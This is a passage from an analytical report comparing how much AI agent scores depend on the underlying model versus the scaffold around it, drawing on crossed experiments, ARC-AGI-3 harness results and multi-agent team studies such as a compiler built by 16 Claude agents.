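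The researchers then moved GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code into scaffolds from their own developers. Both became more consistent from run to run, while their best scores and the order of the models barely changed. The other five models weren't moved, so this isn't a full cross and can't show how they would respond. The order did change when agents could use experience from earlier tasks, which raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average by 0.093 and lowered Gemini-3.1-Pro's by 0.017. The scaffold normally carries such experience from one task to another.

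Comparisons that include more models tend to show a larger effect from the model than from the scaffold. Liu and Han cite results from Agents' Last Exam, the benchmark that ALE-CLI comes from. Scores spanned 16.8 points across twelve models in one scaffold and 4.9 points across five scaffolds with one model. However, twelve scores will usually span a wider range than five even if models and scaffolds vary equally, and most of the results were single runs.

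*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) fitted a statistical model to scores from eight models and four scaffolds on many benchmarks, adjusting for each benchmark's difficulty. The range of estimated model effects was 5.2 times as wide as the range of estimated scaffold effects. However, the analysis has no interaction term, so a scaffold that helps one model and harms another by the same amount would have an estimated effect of zero.

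### Larger effects from the scaffold

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports large scaffold effects. Starace tested nearly every combination of five models and three scaffolds on the two easier levels of GAIA, with three attempts at each question. The first scaffold was a standard ReAct loop. The second used the same model in three separate roles to plan, act and review the results. The third had the model write a complete plan and then carry it out from a fresh context.

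On Level 2 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the ReAct loop and 84% with the three roles, a gap of 28 points. These scores exclude runs that ended because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. The fault mainly affected the two planning scaffolds, and counting those runs as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points. Neither method is quite right, because the agent might have answered some of the excluded questions correctly, and the questions that remain may be easier.

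The ReAct loop had a web browser, while the two planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so the 28-point difference reflects the combined effect of the tools and the control loop. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's Level 2 score also differed by 10.8 points between the two planning scaffolds (86.0% with the complete plan and 75.2% with the three roles). Because those two share the same tools, this is better evidence that the control loop itself can affect the score.

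Starace turned off built-in reasoning in all the models to control costs. Models normally use this reasoning to plan before they act, so his planning scaffolds may have added planning that the models could otherwise have done themselves. The scaffolds' effects could be smaller with reasoning turned on.

Before collecting data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Within the Claude family, this held on the easier level once he excluded the faulty runs. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder level, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. The harder-level result resembles Hu and colleagues' finding that scaffolds still helped strong models on unfamiliar, larger tasks. In *Harness-Bench*, stronger models varied less between scaffolds when 80% of the marks counted as success,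 but not when success required full marks.

*DeltaScience* (2026) has a cleaner comparison between two scaffolds, though only one model ran in both. It used 65 problems from working scientists and industrial researchers, with five runs each and a typical time limit of eight hours. HY4 scored 38.3 in DSH and 27.3 in a scaffold called CodeBuddy, a difference of 11 points (95% interval 6.7 to 15.4). Replacing HY4 with its smaller version inside CodeBuddy lowered the score by 5.1 points, and replacing it with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash inside DSH lowered it by 6.0.

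Timeouts explain only part of the 11-point gap, which is still 8.6 points when timed-out runs are excluded. The gap also does not depend on the 11 tasks in which agents had to plan chemical syntheses with specialised software. HY4 scored zero on those tasks in CodeBuddy, but DSH still led by 10.7 points on the other 54.

The comparison between 11 points and 5 or 6 is weaker evidence. DeltaScience tested only 11 combinations of ten models and eight scaffolds, and HY4 was the only model tested in more than one scaffold. The models it could compare within a scaffold were fairly close in ability. The top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 61.3, which is 23 points above HY4's better result. But it ran only in Codex, so these results don't show how much of that gap comes from the model.

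### Similar scores at different costs

Two scaffolds can produce similar scores while using very different amounts of computation. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds running the same model, and by 4 to 10 points between models in the same scaffold. Each task is worth 2 points, so neither range is precise.

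The number of tokens used per solved task differed up to 40-fold between scaffolds. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose used about 28,000 and OpenCode about 1.15 million. OpenCode took only about a fifth more turns, so longer runs don't explain the difference.

Part of the gap probably comes from differences in how tokens were counted. Goose's figures work out at about 750 tokens per turn, which is implausibly low for a scaffold that sends its instructions and the earlier conversation with every call. Vats and Golev had only a single total from Goose, while their totals for OpenCode and OpenHands included text that the provider had stored and reused. Those two scaffolds, which were counted in the same way, differed by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8.

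Each scaffold also had its own typical way of failing with both models. Goose tended to stop when it got stuck, OpenHands sometimes submitted plausible but wrong work, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. These all count equally as failures in a pass rate, but someone relying on the agent would much rather it stop than return a wrong answer that looks right.

A scaffold that costs more to run doesn't reliably score higher. On Terminal-Bench 4, Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra solved 60% of tasks in Pi at $4.66 per task, but only 52% in DSH at $19.94 per task.

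### The binding constraint thesis

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, make the most general claim for the scaffold's importance. They argue that, on long tasks and among frontier models of comparable ability, the choice of scaffold often affects scores at least as much as the choice of model. They call this the binding constraint thesis.

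To test the thesis, they compare two averages. Scaffold variance is the variance of one model's scores across scaffolds, averaged over models. Model variance is the variance of one scaffold's scores across models, averaged over scaffolds. They accept that finding a larger model variance in a crossed experiment on long tasks with comparable models would count against the thesis.

Zhang and colleagues draw their theoretical argument from control engineering. A model works only from the context the scaffold supplies, so it can correct an error only if the scaffold reports it. They conclude that reliability over a long task is a property of the scaffold, and that a better model can't make up for missing feedback.

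The image-editing case supports part of the argument from control engineering, because Kimi couldn't diagnose a hung command while the scaffold returned nothing. But models started nearly all the repairs in the sample that Li and colleagues examined, and GPT-6 Astra often set time limits to guard against hung commands. Some models can therefore make up for some missing feedback, which the argument rules out.

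In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested three models with each of three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each pair twice. The minimal scaffold had no retries and no way to shorten the history. The full one added retries, summaries, self-checks and the ability to return to an earlier state.

| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
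| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The scaffold variance was 7.8 times the model variance. The scaffold effect is real, since the full scaffold beat the minimal one by 8.5 to 13 points with every model, but the size of the ratio is largely a result of the design. The researchers chose models that were close together on a public leaderboard and built scaffolds that ranged from bare to elaborate. They concede that nobody has a good test of whether models are comparable, because leaderboard scores already depend on scaffolds. SWE-bench Verified is also poorly suited to testing claims about long tasks, because most of its tasks would take an engineer less than an hour.

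They also compare each pair of models across each pair of scaffolds and find that the models' ranking reverses in six of the nine comparisons, the most possible with three models and three scaffolds. Two of the six reversals depend on Kimi's half-point lead over GPT-5.4 in the improved scaffold, a difference of one outcome in 200 attempts.

Their evidence from public leaderboards has a similar weakness. On SWE-bench Pro, the scores of six leading models spanned 4.9 points in a standard scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points by moving from that scaffold to Claude Code. But the comparison between models includes only the best ones, so the range of models is narrow.

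The other crossed experiments are a more independent test. Wang and colleagues prove that the average scaffold variance exceeds the average model variance only when the scaffold's own share of the variation exceeds the model's, because the interaction between them adds equally to both averages. The test therefore only requires comparing the first two columns below, which give percentages of the total variation.

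| Tasks | Model | Scaffold | Interaction and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (Zhang and colleagues' grid) | 3 | 88 | 9 |
| ALE-CLI | 33 | 36 | 31 |
| TUA-Bench | 33 | 30 | 37 |
| Terminal-Bench 4, with Claude, GPT and GLM only | 48 | 11 | 41 |
| Multilingual office work | 44 | 18 | 38 |
| Speeding up networked services | 79 | 6 | 15 |
| Medical tasks | 58 | 12 | 30 |

TUA-Bench, the third benchmark that Li and colleagues used, covers general work in a command-line terminal. The medical row is only weak evidence about the thesis because the models were fairly small.

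Outside Zhang and colleagues' own grid, the scaffold's share exceeds the model's only on ALE-CLI, and only slightly. The two shares are also nearly equal on TUA-Bench, so "often matches" is defensible for some tasks, but "often exceeds" has little support. The scaffold's share also doesn't grow with task length in Li and colleagues' results. It was 30% on TUA-Bench, where agents had 40 minutes, and 11% on Terminal-Bench 4, where they had eight hours, even with the two weakest models removed. Longer tasks may be harder in ways that separate the models more, so this isn't a clean test of length, but the result is the opposite of what the thesis implies.

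Zhang and colleagues sometimes state another version of the thesis, that scaffold and interaction together outweigh the model, and this holds in five of the seven rows. But the interaction depends on the model as much as on the scaffold. If we count it with the model instead, model and interaction together outweigh the scaffold in every row except the first. Part of the interaction reported in the table is also noise, which should not be attributed to either the model or the scaffold.

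All of these experiments compare models that were available at about the same time. That is the right comparison for a company choosing an agent today, and the company may find that the scaffold matters as much as the choice among three leading models. But a forecast based on training compute has to compare models released years apart. Adding a model from 2023 to any of these experiments would probably sharply increase the share of the variation in performance that is due to the model. Even if the binding constraint thesis were true of today's leading models, larger training runs could still account for most of the improvement in agents over a decade.

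## ARC-AGI-3: one model with two very different scores

On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one scaffold and 99.9% in another. This 37-point gap is wider than the 28 points Starace measured for Claude Opus 4.7 on GAIA. It is also easier to interpret, because the two scaffolds differed mainly in what the model could remember. Neither gave it extra tools or advice about the games.

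### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, released the benchmark in March 2026 and described it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game shows a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but is not told what these actions do or how to win. The first level is easy and introduces the basic mechanics, which later levels combine. An agent has to work out the rules by experimenting and remember them from one level to the next.

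The score depends on efficiency as well as success. If people typically finish a level in h actions and the agent takes a actions, it earns

(h / a)²

for that level, up to a cap slightly above 1. It earns nothing for a level it doesn't finish. An agent that takes 20 actions where people took 10 gets 25% of the credit, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the score and the last is worth five fifteenths. An agent that finished only the first three levels, with twice as many actions as people on each, would score 10%.

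A score of 100% is better than an ordinary person would get. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept the games that at least two of them could finish. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 private ones for a competition. Scores on different sets aren't directly comparable. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the public games materially easier, but its current testing policy calls them harder than the semi-private ones. In the same scaffold, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the paper's description.

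### The standard harness and the provider adapter

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same short prompt, which says it is playing a game and should win. The model replies with an action, and the harness includes that reply in later turns, so the model can use its replies to keep notes. In OpenAI's tests with this harness, the model lost its private reasoning (the text it produces before its visible reply) after every action. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold about 40 frames at most, while people take about 50 actions to complete one level of a public game.

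The provider adapter uses the memory features that the model's developer designed for it. For Astra, it keeps the private reasoning from one request to the next. It also uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary instead of deleting the oldest part. ARC Prize's official results, in percent, come from the semi-private games:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
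| Claude Opus 4.6 (best score in March 2026) | 0.5 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 or 81.2 | – |

*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) gives 79% for Fable 5.2, while *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives 81.2%.

The standard-harness column is strong evidence that the model matters. ARC Prize kept to the same minimal kind of scaffold, and the best score rose from under 1% to about 80% in eight months. But the last column shows that the standard harness also held back some very capable models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* breaks Astra's results down by reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies:

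| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Extra inference compute can't explain the adapter's advantage. At maximum effort, running Astra cost $17,332 with the adapter and $26,098 with the standard harness. On games that Astra solved in both scaffolds at the same effort setting, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

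In the standard harness, Astra scored lower with low reasoning effort than with none. This may be because, with no private reasoning, the model thinks in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, some of that thinking may move into private reasoning, which the harness discards. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% with no reasoning effort. This suggests that keeping private reasoning isn't the adapter's only benefit, since there should be little of it to keep. However, each result comes from a single run, and ARC Prize didn't test the adapter's two features separately.

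### OpenAI's two settings

OpenAI had already tested both features on an earlier model. In July 2026, its researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, in the runs they read, Sol thought for a long time before each action but made little progress, because it had to work out the game again on every turn. It could see its past moves and short notes, but not the plans behind them.

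The researchers kept Sol's private reasoning between actions and compacted old messages instead of deleting them. Both are standard settings in ChatGPT and Codex. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

Part of the jump comes from the scoring formula, which squares efficiency. An agent that finished the same levels with 41% fewer actions would also score 2.9 times as much. Sol reached new levels and also played more efficiently, so its tripled score doesn't mean it solved three times as many levels.

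The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. These scores come from different sets of games, since Sol's is from the public games and Opus 5's is the official result. Sol's official score was still 7.8%. There was also a dispute about whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older OpenAI interface that lacked memory features Anthropic's interface already offered.

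Chollet replied that general settings were acceptable if they were available to every customer and not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He ruled out scaffolds that were built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. He accepted that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but thought this was fine if ARC Prize reported the settings and costs clearly. ARC Prize now publishes results for both scaffolds.

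### Added ability or withheld memory

One view is that the adapter added an ability Astra lacked. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that an assembled system scored 99.9%, whereas OpenAI sells a model. ARC Prize also thinks a truly general AI should manage with the standard harness, since the model receives everything it needs and only has to decide what to write down. That decision takes skill, and Astra's replays show it inventing a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the effects of controls and the order of its planned moves. The rise in standard-harness scores suggests that newer models are better at this, and a model that is better still might not need an adapter.

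The other view is that the standard harness lacked the memory the model had learned to use. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning still in the context, and with summaries when a conversation gets too long. The adapter restores those conditions without adding any information about the games.

Loss of memory could also explain failures that ARC Prize had blamed on models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays and reasoning records from the two models, which had both scored under 0.5%. GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but didn't stick to it. In a game about mirrored movement, it noticed the mirroring and then considered Tetris, Frogger and Pong. A model that loses its reasoning after every move could easily behave like this.

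Memory can't explain all the failures. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. It took this theory into the second level and never recovered. A better record of its reasoning might have preserved the mistake.

Withheld memory is the more convincing explanation for the provider adapter's effect. The adapter is general, makes runs cheaper and helps at every level of effort. But Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games with memory alone, and much higher with other scaffolds. Zeng, Wang and colleagues reached 95.35% with Sol in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their scaffold, Schema, has the model write a game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. They reran games that scored below 80 with more reasoning effort and kept the better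 result, which raises the total somewhat. Even so, Schema does more than restore the model's memory, because it also tells the model how to investigate a game.

Such strategies don't always carry over to other games. Before the release, ARC Prize hired researchers to build scaffolds around three of the public games, then tested the scaffolds on the rest. With a scaffold from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

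Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, relies on more general tools. Its report, *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, says Opus 5 could search files and run scripts, and wrote 734 scripts while playing the 25 public games. The report compares the 99.95% score with Opus 5's official 30.16%, but the two scores again come from different sets of games. The scaffold wasn't entirely general either, because it drew on PRO-LONG, a research system that ARC Prize describes as an early partner in testing the benchmark.

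A scaffold can also change the format in which the model receives the game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first level of one game in several formats. With the grid as raw numbers, the model used 200 to 300 actions and failed. With an image, it finished in 12 to 24 actions. Adding a description of the layout and the ability to run code reduced that to 6. Banwait ran each format once and concluded that perception, not planning, is the main obstacle. That can't be true of every model, because Opus 5 finished all the public games in Strands Agents' scaffold without images.

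### Training models inside particular scaffolds

OpenAI's explanation depends on the broader point that a model may do badly when a scaffold changes the conditions it was trained under. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li and colleagues cite two studies of this effect.

One of them describes Polar, a system for reinforcement learning inside existing scaffolds. Polar records the calls between the scaffold and the model and reconstructs the exact sequence of tokens in each run for training, so nobody has to rewrite the scaffold. A Qwen model gained only 0.6 points from this training in Qwen Code, its own developer's scaffold, but 22.6 points in Codex, probably because it was already good at working in Qwen Code and had much more to learn about Codex. A low score in an unfamiliar scaffold may therefore be a poor guide to what the model could do there after some training.

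The other study, by Kim and others, found that further training designed around a scaffold improved agents on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Agents trained in a minimal scaffold got much worse when their tools changed. A minimal scaffold is therefore a less neutral test than it seems, because it favours models that can work without the support they had in training. But the crossed experiments showed that a company's own scaffold isn't always best for its model.

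Skills a model learns inside one scaffold may help it only in similar ones. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper predicts that the best general ideas will move from scaffolds into models over time. Its example is step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way to prompt GPT-3 and later became part of how OpenAI's o1 worked.

### Rodionov's scripted resets

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) investigates why a specialised scaffold helps a model that already has the same tools and information, using GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games.

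His general agent was Codex with a shell, Python and a folder for its files. He used the same code and prompts for ARC-AGI-3, Terminal-Bench and a set of mazes. In a second version, he changed one instruction, telling the agent to stop and report when it was unsure instead of continuing until it had finished. When it stopped, a simple script reminded it of the goal and told it to carry on, but gave no advice about the game.

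Rodionov's specialised agent organised its records by level and attempt and had to keep a written account of how the game worked. It received no extra facts about the rules. When an attempt ended in "game over", a script reset the level so the agent could try again. Rodionov also tested an intermediate version, the stop-and-report agent with scripted restarts. The general agent's instructions already explained that it had to reset the level after a "game over", but in the intermediate version only the script was allowed to do so. The scores are percentages, averaged over two or three runs of the whole set.

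| Model and effort | General agent | Stop and report | With scripted resets | Specialised agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 | 34.9 | 45.9 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 | 52.4 | 61.4 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8 | 77.3 | 84.6 | 92.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6 | 91.0 | 93.3 | 97.9 |

Scripted resets recovered between 34% and 60% of the specialised agent's lead over the stop-and-report version, which is surprisingly large given that the agent already had the rule. Evidently, a model can have the right information and still use it unreliably, and a few lines of code can make up for that.

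Extra computation may also have contributed. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, the version with scripted resets used three times as many tokens as the stop-and-report version, after weighting by type of token. With Sol at maximum effort, it used only 5% more, so extra computation is a less likely explanation there. Rodionov couldn't separate the effect of better use of information from that of additional inference. An agent that gets further in a game also has more left to do, so higher token use can be a result of success as well as a cause.

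The specialised agent's lead over the general one fell from 25.6 points with GPT-5.5 at high effort to 8.3 with Sol at maximum effort. But Sol had much less room to improve. The lead equalled 35% of the points the general agent had missed with GPT-5.5, and 79% with Sol. On SWE-bench with OpenHands and SWE-agent, by contrast, this share fell as Claude models improved.

In Rodionov's results at extra-high effort, a better scaffold raised the score about as much as a newer model did. Moving GPT-5.5 from the general agent to the specialised one added 20.7 points, while keeping the general agent and replacing GPT-5.5 with Sol added 20.4. However, the specialised agent with GPT-5.5 used about four times as many weighted tokens as the general agent with Sol.

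GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on the semi-private games in the standard harness. Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with OpenAI's two settings, and 89.6% on the same games in Rodionov's general agent. Tools and files probably account for much of that difference, but the setups also differed in other ways. Rodionov supplied images and a fuller description of the controls, and allowed up to 1,500 actions per level. ARC Prize normally stops an agent after five times the number of actions a human needs, which also prevents it from attempting later levels. Sol, the newer model, might also have seen the public games in training. Rodionov hid the games' names, but a model could still recognise the games.

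### Offline systems on one GPU

ARC Prize also runs a Kaggle competition in which entrants get no internet access and have to use open models. Each system has nine hours on a single graphics processor to play games that its designers haven't seen. ARC Prize announced the results of the ARC-AGI-3 track on 4 December 2026, and Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won it with 72.56%. That is more than GPT-6.2 Astra scored in the standard harness, although the competition uses different games and lets entrants design their scaffold around the benchmark.

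Progress was very fast. Tufa Labs had also won the first interim prize, for entries up to the end of June, with only 1.21%. Its entry, the Duck, used a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that played by writing and running Python. According to ARC Prize, the team credited its results to better models and the use of images, and found that hand-built tools made the model perform worse. The two scores alone can't show how much of the later improvement came from a better model, a better scaffold or training on similar games.

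Two other entries allow a closer comparison, because both used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on the same type of processor for nine hours. Banwait's system scored 16.53%. It converts each frame into a list of objects and spatial relationships, and marks anything uncertain as a guess for the agent to test. Frieder's system, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026), scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, which also ranks entries on hidden games. His agents ran in Codex and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts.

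The scaffold accounts for only part of the 59-point difference. Frieder put a lot of work into running the model faster on limited hardware. The model's 176 billion parameters would take up about 350 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, but the processor has only 96 gigabytes of memory, so he removed parts of the network and stored most of the rest at three bits per parameter. He also trained a small helper model on records of the agents' play to speed up text generation. The whole set of games has a nine-hour limit, so a faster system can do more reasoning on each game.

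Frieder's system also had some training for the task, but it is hard to isolate how much the training helped. He recorded agents working in the same scaffold and used the recordings for further training, including reinforcement learning. None of this used the test games. Only one ARC-AGI-3 submission used weights from reinforcement learning, and it switched to them only after six of the nine hours. Frieder attributes his results to many complementary choices rather than to any single component.

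Results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles without interaction, show how much specialised training can improve scores on a narrow test. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the 2026 competition's public leaderboard. The previous year's winner, which used a model with 4 billion parameters, scored 24.03% on the private leaderboard. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer could get such gains by generating millions of similar puzzles, solving them, checking the answers and training on the successful reasoning.

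ARC Prize tried to prevent this by making the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones, but developers could still train models on large numbers of invented games. ARC Prize suspects that something similar had happened with the older puzzles, because Gemini 3 used the benchmark's correct colour codes in its reasoning although the prompt hadn't mentioned them. If training on similar games explains part of the rise from under 1% to about 80%, the improvement is still in the underlying model, but it is weaker evidence that models became better at unfamiliar tasks.

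## Teams of agents

The ARC-AGI-3 scaffolds mostly changed what a single agent could remember and how it investigated a game. A scaffold can also run several agents on one task and combine their work. Each agent has its own context, so the team can take in more text than one agent could, and its members can work at the same time. A team also usually uses much more inference compute, so when it beats a single agent, the gain may come from how the team is organised, from the extra compute or, if its members run on different models, from a better model in one of the roles.

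### How a lead agent divides work

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes a common design. Suppose a user asks for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. A lead agent makes a plan and saves it outside the context, because the scaffold cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts several subagents and gives each one a goal, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and limits on what to cover. The subagents search in parallel and return only their findings. If something is missing, the lead agent can start more subagents. A separate agent adds the citations at the end.

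Vague instructions caused many of the early failures. When the lead agent asked only for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Early versions also started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions. Anthropic addressed such problems mainly by improving the prompts.

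The members of a team can be copies of one model with different instructions, or they can be different models. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) proves that a single agent can imitate a team of copies. At each step, a program gives the model the instructions and context that the next team member would have had, so the model produces the same distribution of replies. This takes no more computation than running the team, because the model can reuse stored computation from earlier steps. A team of copies may finish sooner, but it can't do anything that the same model couldn't do in a suitable single-agent scaffold. A team of different models can do things that a single one of them couldn't, if one model has skills that another lacks.

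### Anthropic's 90% gain

On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. This is presumably a relative gain, since Anthropic doesn't give the underlying scores. On a task that involved finding board members, the team succeeded, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

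Extra computation may explain the team's gain over Opus 4 alone. A better model can't, because the subagents ran on the smaller of the two models. In Anthropic's data, single agents used about 4 times as many tokens as ordinary chats and teams about 15 times as many, so a typical team used nearly four times as many tokens as a typical agent. The comparison doesn't show what Opus 4 would have scored alone with as many tokens as the team.

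Anthropic itself attributes most of the benefit to token use. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variance in performance. Including the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised the total to 95%. As in the crossed experiments, these shares depend on what is compared, and token use would look decisive if the models tested were similar.

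In the same account, upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4, released three months later, improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did. This supports the view that the model limits performance. But a team's token budget is nearly four times a single agent's, so the result doesn't show that upgrading the model would have helped more than using a team.

### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

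*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest controlled comparison, which covered 260 combinations of model, benchmark and type of team. The researchers used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave every arrangement the same tools and prompts. In "independent" teams, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without checking them. "Centralised" teams had a lead agent, "decentralised" teams debated until they agreed, and "hybrid" teams had a lead agent and members who could also talk to each other.

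The table shows the single agent's average score and the relative change with the best and worst types of team.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
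| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent can study regulatory news, another company filings and a third the effects on operations, and the lead agent combines their findings. In PlanCraft, by contrast, each step depends on the last. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the diorite into the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see, and a third to craft the wall.

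Kim and colleagues also found that coordination helped less when a single agent was already good. In their regression, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236P

where P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect reaches zero at P = 0.17, which they convert to a success rate of about 45%. Above that, more agents tend to make the result worse.

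The true threshold could be well above or below 45%, because the 95% interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155. The second coefficient, on which the claim depends, is no longer significant at the usual level after correction for the number of coefficients tested. Kim and colleagues call the finding robust, but the coefficient that passes their stricter checks is the one for the single agent's score, which mostly shows that some tasks are easier than others. Chance also produces some of this pattern, since a single agent that scored well partly through luck will tend to look better than the team compared with it. Still, the rule matched 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

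Centralised teams must have used about three times as many tokens as single agents, although the study's design suggests more equal budgets. The teams and single agents had almost the same overall success rate (46.3% and 46.6%), but single agents achieved about three times as many successes per thousand tokens. The extra computation may account for part of the gain in finance.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

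*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026, describes a much longer project. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler from scratch. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run, and this one had to be able to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

The team had no lead agent. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and claimed a task by adding a small text file, such as "parse_if_statement.txt", to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the second agent to choose a different one. When an agent finished a task, it merged its changes with everyone else's and deleted the text file. The scaffold then started a new session with an empty context, so agents depended on notes left in the project during earlier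 sessions.

This worked well while there were hundreds of failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, which was effectively one enormous task. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved the problem by using GCC, an established compiler, for a random selection of most of the kernel's files and the new compiler for the rest. If the kernel then failed to run, the fault lay in the files the new compiler had handled. Different agents could then work on different files and find different bugs. Whether a task can be divided therefore depends partly on the scaffold. A comparison like Kim and colleagues' can't capture this effect when it gives every team the same tools.

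The agents wrote 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, using nearly 2,000 sessions at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. It still relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, and its programs were less efficient than those GCC produces with all optimisation turned off. According to Willison (2026), Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

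Carlini gave every generation of Claude 4 models the same project. The early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, produced one that could compile Linux. This is good evidence that the model had been the limit, though Carlini doesn't say whether the earlier models had the same scaffold. He spent most of his own effort on tests and feedback for the agents. He also didn't give a single Opus 4.6 agent the same budget, so the experiment can't show how much the team contributed beyond speed.

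Even with 16 agents, the project eventually stalled. New features often broke old ones, and Carlini tried hard to fix several of the remaining limitations but didn't fully succeed. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do.

### Comparisons at equal budgets

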